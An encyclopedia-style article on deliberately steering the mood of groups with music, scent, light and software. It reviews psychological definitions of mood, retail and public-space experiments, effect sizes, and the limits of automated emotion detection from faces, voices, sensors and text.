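# Deliberate AI steering of collective mood and where it becomes manipulation

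## Mood, groups and what it means to steer them

Mood steering means choosing what a group of people sees, hears or smells in order to move the group's mood towards a target. Shop managers do it with background music and event organisers with lighting. Streaming services can do it with playlists, social platforms with the order of posts, and governments with campaigns. The practice is old, but software now makes many of the choices, often for millions of people at once, and can check the result and adjust. Psychologists study how moods arise and how to measure them. Engineers in affective computing build software that estimates, responds to or tries to change human feelings. Philosophers and lawyers argue about when such influence becomes manipulation, which roughly means influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person.

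### Mood and emotion

A mood is a diffuse feeling that lasts minutes to days and need not be about anything. An emotion is shorter and is about something. Grzankowski and Textor, in *Moods*, illustrate the difference with an angry colleague. If the colleague is in an angry mood, you will get by if you are careful and don't tease them, but if they are angry with you, being careful is pointless.

Ordinary people and academics distinguish emotion from mood slightly differently. In *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, Beedie, Terry and Lane compared written answers from 106 non-academics with 65 contributions to the academic literature. The non-academics most often named cause as the difference (65%), then duration (40%). Among the academics, 62% named duration and 41% named intentionality, which means being about something. Duration is the weaker criterion because someone can be low for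 weeks, but, as Grzankowski and Textor point out, it is odd to say that the person still has the feeling while asleep. They conclude that a mood is a disposition to feel and react in certain ways. If they are right, nobody can reliably tell a person's mood from their face at a single moment, because an irritable person may show nothing until someone annoys them.

A mood can have a cause without being about that cause, and the person may not know what caused it. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, the psychologist James Russell (2003) uses "core affect" for the simple feeling of being good or bad, energised or drained, and defines mood as prolonged core affect with no object. He argues that people have no direct access to what changes their core affect, so they guess. He cites an experiment in which Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger changed people's core affect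 with images too brief to notice. In some circumstances people experienced the change as a mood, and in others as a liking for a drink, an effect that could be useful to someone selling it.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists usually place feelings on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Excitement is pleasant with high arousal, and contentment is pleasant with low arousal. Anxiety is unpleasant with high arousal, and lethargy is unpleasant with low arousal.

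*A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) provides the standard map of feelings. Russell gave 36 undergraduates 28 feeling words to sort into eight categories, then asked them to arrange the categories in a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten of the 36 produced exactly the order he had predicted, and most of the others came close. With pleasure at 0 degrees and arousal at 90, "happy" was at about 8 degrees and "excited" at about 49. Those tasks test how people think about feelings in general, so Russell also analysed 343 people's reports of how they felt at the time.

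Describing mood only by valence and arousal loses some information. "Afraid" and "angry" sit almost on top of each other on Russell's circle, so a system that uses only these two numbers will have trouble telling a frightened crowd from a furious one. Using a single number loses much more. In an example from *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults*, hard interval exercise might leave people energised and gentle stretching might leave them calm, but "better mood" describes both.

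The term "positive affect" is particularly confusing. *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains that the scale of that name runs from sluggish to excited, so it mixes pleasantness with energy. Contented but sleepy customers in a café would score somewhere in the middle. An operator who reports a rise in positive affect may have done little more than make people more alert.

### The mood of a group

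Collective mood is the distribution of moods across a group at one time, including its average and spread. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect* (Prabhu, Tsfasman and colleagues, 2025) defines group affect as the mood or emotion that members hold in common, and studies teams with a shared task. People in a meeting, shoppers in a department store and users of a feed all have a distribution of moods. The narrower definition suits the meeting, but it suits the store less well, because several hundred strangers there share little besides the music, and it has no obvious application to feed users who never meet.

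The spread of feelings in a group matters as well as the average. Hinsz and Bui (2023), in *Socially Shared Affect*, reviewed research on feelings in groups and concluded that many of the patterns are visible only in how members' responses are distributed. Barsade, Ward and colleagues (2000), in *To Your Heart's Content*, studied 62 American top management teams. Teams whose members differed more in how cheerful and energetic they were tended to have worse financial results, and teams that were both mixed and low on average reported the most conflict and the least cooperation. The study measured lasting temperament, so it is only indirect evidence about passing moods. *A Theoretical Examination of Mixed Group Mood* (2014) applies the idea to mood itself, with a term for groups in which some members feel good while others feel bad.

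A group's average mood rating can hide how individual people feel. In an invented example, five people in a waiting room rate how pleasant they feel from 0 to 10, and then somebody turns on cheerful music.

| Person | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| B | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| C | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| D | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| E | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |

The average rose by 0.6 and a majority feel better, but D and E feel clearly worse, and E started lowest. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, rose from about 0.6 to about 2.6. Whether the music succeeded depends on what it was meant to do, but a dashboard with only the bottom row would show a success.

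Even the full distribution can mislead if nobody tracks individuals. If the only change had been that C and E swapped their first ratings, 6 and 4, the distribution would be the same before and after, even though one person's rating had risen two points and the other's had fallen two.

### The steering loop

Steering in its full form is a loop with five steps. A railway operator, for example, might use it to calm a hall full of delayed passengers.

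1. Estimate the mood. Staff reports, noise levels or camera software suggest that the crowd is tense: low valence, high arousal.
2. Choose a stimulus, such as slower music, softer light or a more informative announcement.
3. Deliver it.
4. Let it spread. Passengers respond to each other as well as to the music.
5. Measure the result, compare it with the target, and go round again.

Psychologists use the same structure to describe how people manage their own feelings. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, describes a surgeon or athlete who monitors an inner state, compares it with a reference value such as the best level of arousal for the task, and acts to reduce the difference. There, the person who feels the mood also chooses the target, whereas in the railway hall the operator chooses it and the passengers may not know that there is one.

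Each step can go wrong. If the estimate in the first step is poor, the operator corrects a mood that nobody has. Nobody can fully control the fourth step, since members of a group sometimes catch a feeling and sometimes react against it. In a study by Prabhu and colleagues, trained observers labeled the mood of working groups in 15-second windows and found that members' expressions tended to converge in emotionally intense moments and diverge in neutral ones. At the fifth step, the operator may credit the music when the average mood in the hall improved only because the angriest passengers gave up and took a taxi.

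Many real systems run only part of the loop. A shop with a fixed playlist chooses and delivers music without estimating or measuring anything. Other systems estimate mood without trying to change it. A music service might detect that a listener is sad and offer sad songs because sad listeners tend to play them.

### Goal, means and side effect

People who argue about mood steering are often talking about different kinds of system. In some, changing mood is the stated goal. In others, it is a means to something else, such as sales. In a third kind, nobody aims to change mood, but it shifts as a side effect of optimising something else.

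*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025), which covers 207 papers on software that considers users' feelings when recommending things, includes examples of the first two. A person who wants cheering up gets an upbeat film, and the purpose is to improve their mood. The survey also describes how matching products to shoppers' emotions can raise engagement and perhaps their intention to buy, in which case the feeling is useful to the seller because of what it leads to.

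Engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or linger, is the system most often suspected of changing moods as a side effect. If people reply more to posts that make them angry, the software moves those posts up, and users' moods may change, even though no engineer set a mood as a target and no part of the system estimates one. This is not mood steering under the definition above, because nobody chose the posts in order to change a mood, but it can still change moods more than a deliberate attempt would.

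One way to tell the cases apart is to ask how the operator would react if only the mood had changed. The maker of a meditation app would be pleased. A shop owner whose customers became happier but bought no more would probably change the music. The team behind an engagement-ranked feed might never find out, because it does not measure mood. A case can also change category. If the team learns that its ranking makes users angry, and keeps the ranking because angry users stay longer, it is now using their anger as a means of keeping them.

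The category does not determine whether the influence is acceptable. A government that wants a calm public for its own sake may have worse motives than a baker who lets the smell of bread drift into the street to attract customers.

### How large is an effect?

Studies of mood report results in many units, and Cohen's d puts them on a common scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation:

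d = (average of the steered group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

If people in a silent room average 5.0 on the pleasantness scale, people in a room with music average 5.4, and the standard deviation within each room is 2, then d is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The statistics guide *Benchmarks* points out that Jacob Cohen, who proposed these labels, warned that they were arbitrary and should be used only in fields with no better standard.

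If d is 0.2 and moods in both rooms follow bell-shaped distributions, a random person from the music room feels better than a random person from the silent room about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If d is 0.02, the figure is 50.6. Effects on large platforms can be that small or smaller, and the best-known example is the Facebook experiment on emotional posts.

An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations on the mood of ten million people can be harmless or serious, depending on how it is distributed. Suppose the effect is downward, and call anyone more than two standard deviations below the old average "very low". If everybody drops by the same 0.02, about 11,000 more people become very low, but all of them were already just above the line, and each moved by 0.04 points on the ten-point scale, which nobody would notice. If instead 1% of users drop by two full standard deviations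 and the rest feel nothing, the average effect is still 0.02, but 100,000 people feel much worse. The moral question depends mostly on which of these is happening, and the average alone doesn't show that.

Small effects could also matter if they are repeated. Funder and Ozer argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that a correlation of 0.05 (a d of about 0.1), if reliably estimated, explains very little about a single event but may still be consequential before long. Others think psychologists use this argument too readily. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari and colleagues examined 48 citations of a prominent defence of small effects. They report that 31 were used to justify an effect's importance, and that none of the citing articles considered any argument against its importance. Primbs and colleagues, in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for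 a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, want evidence, or at least falsifiable reasoning, before anyone claims that a small effect matters. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) argues that effects can shrink as well as grow over time.

The sceptics have a good case about mood. Most moods fade within days and people get used to things, so a daily nudge of 0.02 can't be assumed to add up to 7.3 over a year without evidence that the effect accumulates. Purchases and clicks, however, do add up for the operator. If a slightly better mood leads one extra customer in a thousand to buy, ten million customers make 10,000 extra purchases, even though each customer's mood has barely changed. An effect can therefore be worth a lot to the operator while doing almost nothing, good or bad, for each person.

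### No neutral baseline

Every effect size compares a steered condition with a baseline, such as silence, a random playlist or a chronological feed, and the baseline always has some influence too. "A person always has core affect," Russell writes in his 2003 paper, and he pictures a point that keeps moving around the map in response to events inside and outside the body. People cannot consciously detect some of the causes, such as very low-frequency sound. A person's mood can be neutral, meaning at the centre of the map, but a room always has some light and some level of noise, and silence in a restaurant has its own effect. A chronological feed passes on the mood of whoever posted last and gives the most space to whoever posts most.

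So the size of an effect depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people's mood averages 5.0 in silence, 5.3 with a random playlist and 5.4 with one that software chose to cheer them up, again with a standard deviation of 2. The chosen playlist has a d of 0.2 against silence but only 0.05 against the random playlist, because most of the improvement over silence came from hearing any music at all.

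Defenders of mood-setting argue that because every room puts people in some mood, a manager who picks a pleasant one is only doing what the architect and the weather already did, and that leaving mood to chance is also a choice, often a worse one. This argument rules out the demand that operators stop influencing mood altogether, but it does not show that all influences are alike. Unlike the weather, an operator who runs the full loop has a target and keeps adjusting until the group reaches it, and that target may serve the operator more than the group. Critics can accept that influence is unavoidable and still object to who sets the target, what it is for, and whether the people in the room know about it.

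## Music, scent and light in shops and public places

Atmospherics is the design of music, scent, light and colour in a place to affect the people in it. The marketing scholar Philip Kotler gave the word this use in 1973. He meant designing shops to produce particular emotions in buyers that make them more likely to buy, so the buyer's mood is a means to a sale. Most researchers have the same priorities, and carefully measure how much people spend and how long they stay, but often don't ask them how they felt.

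### The model behind the research

Most studies rely on a model that the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell published in 1974. In the model, a stimulus such as music changes how people feel, which leads to either approach (staying, exploring, talking to people, buying) or avoidance. Mehrabian and Russell measured feelings on three scales: pleasure, arousal and dominance, meaning how much in control a person feels. Shop researchers mostly dropped dominance, leaving pleasure, also called valence, and arousal.

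In this model, arousal increases approach in a pleasant place and avoidance in an unpleasant one. Lively music should therefore help a shop that people already enjoy and drive them out of one they don't.

Later versions add ways for a store to influence shoppers without changing their emotions. *The Influence of Music*, a thesis on supermarkets, draws on a version by Lam (2001), in which a store also triggers thoughts and bodily responses. This matters for interpreting the experiments, because sales can change without any change in mood if slow music makes shoppers walk slowly or an accordion makes them think of France.

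### Muzak and the working day

From the 1940s, the Muzak company tried to schedule workers' moods with a system called Stimulus Progression, which it sold to factories and offices. The company grew out of the work of George Squier, an American general who wanted to send music to customers over wires. Staff scored each instrumental recording for how stimulating it was, based on its tempo, rhythm and instruments. They then arranged the recordings in blocks of about 15 minutes, each livelier at the end than at the start, with silence between blocks. The liveliest music played in the middle of the morning and afternoon, when the company expected workers to tire.

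Stimulus Progression had a target and chose music to reach it, but did not measure how workers felt. It relied on a guess about how the average worker feels at three in the afternoon. Software that picks the music can now replace that guess with an estimate.

Ronald Milliman, a marketing professor who looked into Muzak's research, told Freakonomics Radio that the company claimed its music reduced staff turnover, raised productivity, and even increased cows' milk production and chickens' egg production. He did not find the research very scientific. The podcast Skeptoid is more favorable, noting that very little research has found Stimulus Progression less effective than advertised. But this is weak support, because few independent researchers tested the method. Skeptoid also says that the industry later stopped trying to change people's energy levels and concentrated on keeping shoppers relaxed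 so that they would stay longer and buy more.

### Slow music in shops

Milliman published the best-known test of that idea in 1982. The manager of a supermarket in the Dallas–Fort Worth area let him control the store's music for nine weeks. Milliman first asked shoppers which pieces they considered slow and which fast, then defined slow as about 72 beats per minute or fewer and fast as about 94 or more. On different days, the store played slow instrumental music, fast instrumental music or none. Graduate students timed shoppers with stopwatches while pretending to study cans of peas.

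Shoppers moved significantly faster on days with fast music. The store took in about $12,000 a day with fast music and about $16,000 with slow music. *It is all in the mix* (Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2011) gives the average difference in sales as 38.2%. Most shoppers leaving the store could not say whether they had heard music.

The 38% is the gap between slow and fast music, though people often quote it as the effect of playing slow music. According to Freakonomics Radio, neither kind differed much, statistically, from no music at all, so a manager with a silent store had no reason to expect a 38% gain from playing slow music. Milliman's explanation, that people who walk more slowly see more things they need or want, also has little to do with mood.

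Milliman's study covered one store for nine weeks, split between three conditions, so each condition had about three weeks of trading. Weather or a holiday can change a supermarket's sales over such a short period, and Knoferle and colleagues note that Milliman did not report controlling for such influences. A later supermarket study, *Effects of music in service environments* (Herrington, 1996), cast doubt on Milliman's result. It found no observable effect of tempo or volume, but shoppers who liked the music spent more time and money. Liking is closer to pleasure than tempo is, so this finding fits the Mehrabian-Russell model better than Milliman's does.

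Knoferle and colleagues tested the effects of tempo and mode in three Swiss department stores. Western listeners tend to hear major keys as happy and minor keys as sad. The researchers used software to classify 330 pop and rock songs, had a musicologist correct the errors, and made four playlists of 24 songs. When the music was in a major key, tempo made no difference to sales. When it was in a minor key, sales were 12% higher with slow songs than with fast ones. Sales were also higher with slow minor songs than with major songs at either tempo.

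Sales were highest with the saddest playlist, which was slow music in a minor key. Knoferle and colleagues offer two explanations. Listeners may enjoy slow minor music because the combination is familiar, or the music may make them sad, and sad people tend to spend more. The difference matters morally, because the shop improves its customers' mood in the first case and worsens it in the second. The study did not measure mood, so it can't show which explanation is right. The sales evidence is also limited. Although the study used 60 checkouts, all three stores changed music together, and each playlist ran for only three days.

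The largest experiment on tempo avoids that problem. In *Background Music in Retail*, Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman (2025) assigned all 140 Dutch stores of a beauty chain to slow or fast playlists for six weeks, with 70 stores in each group. They balanced the groups beforehand on the previous year's sales. Tempo had no significant effect on turnover, and the estimated effect of slow music was slightly negative. The margin of error is compatible with a gain of several per cent, but not with one close to 38%.

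Slow music did raise the measure of sales to members of the chain's loyalty scheme (p = 0.013). Krywuczky and colleagues had predicted a stronger effect on loyal customers, who visit more often, so they did not find this result simply by searching the data. But if members bought more and total sales didn't rise, other customers may have bought less, and the chain gained nothing overall.

### Slow music in restaurants

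Milliman's second study, from 1986, covered 1,382 customers of one restaurant on Fridays and Saturdays over eight weeks. When the music was slow, diners spent more on alcohol and stayed longer, 56 minutes compared with 45 according to Changing Minds' *faster music*. According to the same summary, waiters served food faster when the music was fast, so some of the difference in dining time may have come from the music's effect on the staff.

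In *How Does Background Music Affect Dining Duration, Tips and Bill Amounts*, Malcman, Azar and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 282 tables of one or two adults at an Italian restaurant in Tel Aviv. They randomly assigned days to slow songs, fast songs or the usual mixture, all from the restaurant's own playlist. Diners stayed 80 minutes on average with slow music, 69 with the usual mixture and 57 with fast music. Bills did not differ. Tips were higher with fast music than with the usual mixture once the researchers controlled for the bill and other variables, perhaps because diners felt the service was quick.

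A difference of 23 minutes is large, and useful to a restaurant with a queue outside. But Malcman and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) by Trompeta and colleagues, which found no significant effect of tempo on length of stay or spending in tourism and hospitality. Malcman and colleagues could not ask diners about their mood without revealing the experiment, so their suggestion that fast music may have cheered diners up and made them generous is a guess.

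### French music and German wine

*The influence of in-store music on wine selections* (North, Hargreaves and McKendrick, 1999) describes what is probably the most famous experiment in the field, first reported in *Nature* in 1997. The researchers set up a display of four French and four German wines in an English supermarket, with flags to show which was which. For two weeks, the display played French accordion music and German beer-cellar music on alternate days. According to *Chardonnay Chauvinism* (Browne, 1997), the team matched the wines for price and dryness and swapped the bottles' positions halfway through.

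The Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* gives the number of bottles sold:

| | French wine | German wine | French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French music | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| German music | 12 | 22 | 35% |

Researchers questioned 44 of the buyers, about half. According to Idiolect's *music, wine and will* (2006), only one named the music as a reason without prompting, and when asked directly, only six said it had influenced them.

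Those answers alone don't prove that anyone was wrong, because many buyers would have chosen the same wine anyway. The sales figures are stronger evidence, because the French share differed by 48 percentage points between the two kinds of day. If each bottle had its own buyer and the same sort of people came on both kinds of day, the music decided the choice for about half of them, yet only 14% of those questioned thought it had influenced them. With only 82 bottles, the true difference could be as low as about 30 points, but that is still double the 14%. These figures don't show whether a sign explaining the music would have cancelled the effect.

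A larger study, *In-store selection of wine* (2003), observed 435 visitors to a wine store under various kinds of nationally typical music and found no significant effect on what they bought. Both results may be right, since people who go to a specialist shop may know what they want, whereas a supermarket customer choosing between two similar bottles can be swayed by a small cue. A later study by North and two colleagues fits this explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior* describes the study's results as a sign that people are more open to such cues when they are mentally overloaded. But the first result may instead have been chance, since it was a huge effect in a small study and the larger study did not find it.

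Even if the effect is real, it is a poor example of mood steering. North and colleagues argue that the music brought to mind what people knew about France or Germany, which could influence their choices without making them feel better or worse. An experiment in an American wine store may work the same way. Areni's *The influence of background music on shopping behavior* reports that classical music led customers to choose more expensive wine than Top 40 music did, but not to buy more of it. Areni's explanation is that classical music fits the idea of buying wine.

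### What the studies show together

*Calibrating 30 years of experimental research*, by Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, pooled 66 studies from 1982 to 2016, with 135 effects and 15,621 participants. It compared music with no music, scent with no scent, and warm colours (red, orange, yellow) with cool ones (mostly blue, green and violet). It reports effects as correlations (r), for which 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The last column of the table converts these to Cohen's d using d = 2r / √(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size.

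| Stimulus | Outcome | Number of effects | r | 95% interval | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Arousal | 11 | 0.042 | −0.021 to 0.106 | 0.08 |
| Music | Pleasure | 12 | 0.098 | 0.043 to 0.153 | 0.20 |
| Music | Satisfaction | 5 | 0.226 | 0.170 to 0.282 | 0.46 |
| Music | Intentions | 19 | 0.130 | 0.078 to 0.181 | 0.26 |
| Scent | Arousal | 14 | 0.079 | 0.033 to 0.124 | 0.16 |
| Scent | Pleasure | 18 | 0.093 | 0.039 to 0.148 | 0.19 |
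| Scent | Satisfaction | 4 | 0.183 | 0.099 to 0.268 | 0.37 |
| Scent | Intentions | 21 | 0.054 | 0.013 to 0.094 | 0.11 |
| Warm colours | Arousal | 9 | 0.157 | 0.020 to 0.294 | 0.32 |
| Warm colours | Pleasure | 8 | 0.031 | −0.129 to 0.192 | 0.06 |
| Warm colours | Satisfaction | 7 | −0.254 | −0.299 to −0.210 | −0.53 |
| Warm colours | Intentions | 7 | −0.057 | −0.190 to 0.076 | −0.11 |

Music and scent each improve pleasure, the outcome closest to mood, by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Satisfaction improves more, but it is a judgement of the shop ("Shopping in this store is a positive experience"), which can improve even if the shopper's mood doesn't. "Intentions" covers what people said they would do and, in some studies, what they actually spent.

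The effects varied widely around these averages. The effect of scent on pleasure ranged from −0.193 to 0.331 across individual studies, so in some of them scent apparently made people feel worse. Scent pleased people more in samples with a higher proportion of women (0.176 against 0.069). Music had a stronger effect on intentions in service businesses than in shops (0.200 against 0.112). Warm colours raised arousal strongly in online studies (0.401) but barely at all in retail ones (0.040), so painting a shop red may do little to excite customers.

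Publication bias probably inflates these figures, since studies that find an effect are easier to publish and only two of the 66 were unpublished. Roschk and colleagues checked for it by calculating how many unpublished null results would make each average non-significant. It would take 77 for music and pleasure, just above the usual safety threshold of 70, and 49 for scent and arousal, well below the threshold of 80. The test is lenient because it assumes that the missing studies found nothing on average, when some may have found the opposite effect. It also doesn't estimate how much the missing studies would shrink an effect that remained significant. Roschk and colleagues also corrected the correlations upwards for imprecise questionnaires, which is standard practice but makes the effects somewhat larger than a shop would see in its own surveys.

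Later meta-analyses report more positive results. *Does Smell Sell?* (Weingarden, 2019), a press release from the American Marketing Association, describes one by Roschk and Hosseinpour that covers 671 effects from 64 experiments on scent. Pleasant scents raised customers' responses by 3 to 15% on average. The release also estimates that spending could rise by up to 23% if scent is used ideally, meaning a simple, familiar one that suits the shop, such as lavender at a French florist. Percentages are an awkward measure of feelings because they depend on how the scale is numbered. A rise from 4.0 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 5%, but if the same scale runs from 0 to 6, the rise is from 3.0 to 3.2, which is nearly 7%. The release warns that scent can intensify bad experiences such as waiting or making a complaint, so using it in a hall full of delayed passengers would be risky.

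Fong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analytic comparison of scent effect between retailing and hospitality*, pooled 102 effects from 55 articles and found that scent had positive effects on feelings, thoughts and behaviour in both retailing and hospitality. They report stronger effects on thoughts and behaviour in hospitality, but no such difference for feelings. Oduro and De Nisco (2023), in *Beauty in the eyes of the beholder*, reviewed 76 articles on the look of shops and websites and found average correlations of 0.28 for product display, 0.24 for colour, 0.23 for layout and 0.22 for lighting. Across all four, the effect was 0.21 on emotional states and 0.32 on intentions.

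That last pair of numbers is a problem for the Mehrabian-Russell model. If a stimulus affects intentions only by way of a feeling, then in the simplest version of the model the correlations multiply:

r(stimulus, intention) = r(stimulus, feeling) × r(feeling, intention)

If atmospherics affected intentions only through feeling, its effect on intentions couldn't be larger than its effect on feeling, because no correlation is larger than 1. Yet Oduro and De Nisco found a larger effect on intentions, and so did Roschk and colleagues for music (0.130 on intentions, 0.098 on pleasure). If pleasure and intentions correlate at 0.5, music should change intentions by about 0.05 under this model, less than half of what Roschk and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because different studies measured different outcomes and the two averages for music are within each other's margin of error. The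 results for scent fit the model. But much of the effect of atmospherics on behaviour probably doesn't pass through mood. Sales are therefore poor evidence of whether a shop has changed how its customers feel, whether they rise or stay the same.

### Stations, platforms and nightlife streets

In places other than shops, operators use music and light mostly to calm people or to keep some of them away, and many in the trade believe this works. Areni (2003) interviewed 90 managers of hotels, restaurants and pubs for *Exploring managers’ implicit theories of atmospheric music*. Some of the managers' theories were that music encourages or discourages anti-social behaviour, and Areni counted these among the more novel ideas that went beyond earlier research.

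Classical music in stations is the most familiar case. In 2003, London Underground began playing it at Elm Park, a station with a history of trouble. Press reports from 2005 credited the music with falls of 33% in robberies, 25% in assaults on staff and 37% in vandalism. These figures only compare incidents before and after the music began. Operators tend to try such schemes where trouble is unusually bad, and unusually bad periods tend to improve anyway. Without figures from similar stations that played no music, nobody can say how much of the fall the music caused.

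Crime figures also don't show how the music affected anyone's mood. It may have soothed people, or it may have annoyed teenagers enough that they went elsewhere, which in the model's terms is displeasure followed by avoidance. In that case, some of the trouble may have moved with them to the next station or the car park. A transport operator may reasonably be satisfied with either outcome, but the music would have calmed people only in the first.

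Blue light on railway platforms has better evidence and much higher stakes. Several Japanese railway companies installed blue lamps, hoping to calm people at risk of suicide. *Does the installation of blue lights on train platforms prevent suicide?* (Matsubayashi, Sawada and Ueda, 2013) compared 71 stations of one company, 11 of which had installed the lamps, over about a decade. It estimated that the lamps reduced suicides by 84%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 97%. The interval is wide because suicides at any one station are rare, so the lamps may have prevented nearly all suicides at those stations or only about one in seven. Ichikawa, Inada and Kumeji replied in 2014 that the lamps can matter only after dark, and that most railway suicides in Japan happen by day or away from stations. The lamps could therefore prevent far fewer deaths than the 84% figure suggests.

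The study compared deaths and did not measure mood, so the calming effect remains a hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that passengers took the unusual light as a sign that somebody was watching. The reason hardly matters to a railway company if the lamps save lives, but it does matter to anyone who cites them as proof that coloured light can calm a crowd.

Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven, has come closest to the full steering loop in a public place. In the 2010s the city and its partners fitted the street with cameras, sound sensors and lamps with adjustable colour and brightness. Researchers from the local technical university studied whether changing the lighting could defuse tension before fights broke out. The project is known much more for its sensors than for any measured fall in violence.

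A fall in violence would be hard to detect even if the lamps worked. Suppose the street has two violent incidents on an average weekend night, and special lighting prevents a fifth of them. If incidents occur independently, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 176 nights with the special lighting and 176 without. At two nights a week, that takes more than three years. In that time bars will open and close, policing will change, and the city will probably want to adjust the lamps.

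## How software estimates the mood of a group

Software has to infer mood from things that tend to vary with it, such as a smile, a heartbeat or a choice of words. It records these, and a model turns the recording into a label ("angry") or a position on the valence and arousal scales. Developers usually train the model on recordings for which they already have an answer, called the ground truth, and then test it on new recordings.

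The emotion labels used to train and test a model may come from people's own reports, from strangers who guess what those people felt, or from the situation, as when researchers label people sad because they were shown a sad film. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that every such measure depends on human judgement to some degree. A high test score therefore shows that the model agrees with those judgements, which may be wrong. If strangers supplied the labels, for example, the model has learned to predict strangers' guesses.

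Most detectors also analyze a single moment, such as one video frame or one post, so estimating a mood takes repeated readings of the same people over minutes or hours.

### Faces

Software that reads faces finds each face in a video frame, scores its movements, and converts the scores into emotions. Many systems score movements with the Facial Action Coding System, a numbered list of facial muscle movements, such as raising the inner brow. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a large study from 2024, took one frame per second from each video, scored 36 features (31 muscle movements and five others, such as a hand over the face), and averaged the scores over the video.

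The last step assumes that particular movements go with particular emotions, and psychologists disagree about how far that is true. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the average correlation between the expected expression and measures of the emotion was only 0.32. People made the full expected expression in about 19% of emotional episodes. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled in the way psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than the winner's self-reported happiness did.

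Barrett and colleagues conclude that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer anger from a scowl. Most of the studies they reviewed did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion.

Psychologists who defend the link between facial expressions and emotion, including Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, replied that the theory of six emotions, each with one fixed expression, is too crude to test. They argue that people express many more emotions, in blends and variations. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues supported this view in *Nature* in 2021, using software to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 types of expression tended to occur in similar contexts, such as weddings or fireworks, around the world. But these contexts don't show what people felt, since people at weddings smile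 for many reasons.

The 2024 study deals with that objection by using people's reports of what they felt. It analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they were watching, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the experiences they reported. This is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings, at least in rich countries that share a lot of media.

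Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies in northern Tanzania that found little sign that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. Both tested how people interpret faces, not how their own faces move. Barrett and colleagues could find no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a remote society. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that even actors posing for detailed scenarios produced moderately consistent and distinctive expressions for only three of 13 emotion categories: fear, happiness and surprise.

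The two sides' findings are compatible, because a pattern can be real across 45,000 videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels. The evidence doesn't justify concluding that a particular passenger is angry, but it leaves open whether software could infer something about a group's mood from ten thousand faces at once.

### Voices and wearable sensors

Software that analyzes voices measures pitch, loudness, speed and tone. Arousal is generally easier to estimate from these than valence, because delighted people and furious people both get louder and faster. The emotion labels for the recordings often come from listeners' judgements or from having actors read the same sentence with different emotions, and acted anger may not sound much like real anger. In a crowd, voices overlap, so a microphone may measure little more than volume, which rises both when a team scores and when a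 fight breaks out.

Wristbands and similar devices record heart rate, the variation between heartbeats, skin temperature and sweat. The usual ground truth is wearers' answers when their phone asks how they feel. But heart rate can rise from climbing stairs as well as from emotion, and Barrett and colleagues note that bodily changes don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another. Wu, Cmentowski and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Smart Workplaces*, add that the signals are often unstable because sensors bother the wearer and conditions in the room change. They also mention proposals to combine sensors with self-reports. That may work for an office team who agree to it, but a shop can't fit its customers with sensors.

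### Counting words

The simplest way to estimate feelings from text is to count emotional words. The best-known program is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which Facebook's researchers used in their experiment on emotional posts. Hunter and Grant explain in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective* that LIWC assigns each word or phrase to one or more categories and reports the percentage of the text in each.

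Counting words goes wrong when their meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. "I am not happy about this delay" has one positive word out of seven, so it scores 14% for positive emotion. "Great, another cancelled train. Love standing in the cold" has two out of nine and scores 22%. If worse service leads to more sarcastic complaints like this, a dashboard that counts words could show passengers' mood improving.

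Even without such mistakes, people's words may not match their feelings. In four studies by Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019, *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*), young adults reported how they felt throughout the day. Their feelings and the emotional words they used on Facebook did not predict each other. Simulations with increasing amounts of data did produce significant relationships, but in three of six models these ran in the wrong direction, so more data can make a platform more confident of a wrong answer. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were consistently predicted how the writers felt, which shows that the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

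### Language models

Language models take the whole sentence into account, so they rarely mistake "not happy" for happiness, but they can still misread an ironic comment about a late train if the text doesn't mention the delay. A user can ask the model for a label. The prompt in *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (2026), for example, limits the model to joy, surprise, love, anger, sadness and fear. With no neutral option, the model has to assign an emotion even to "The meeting is at three."

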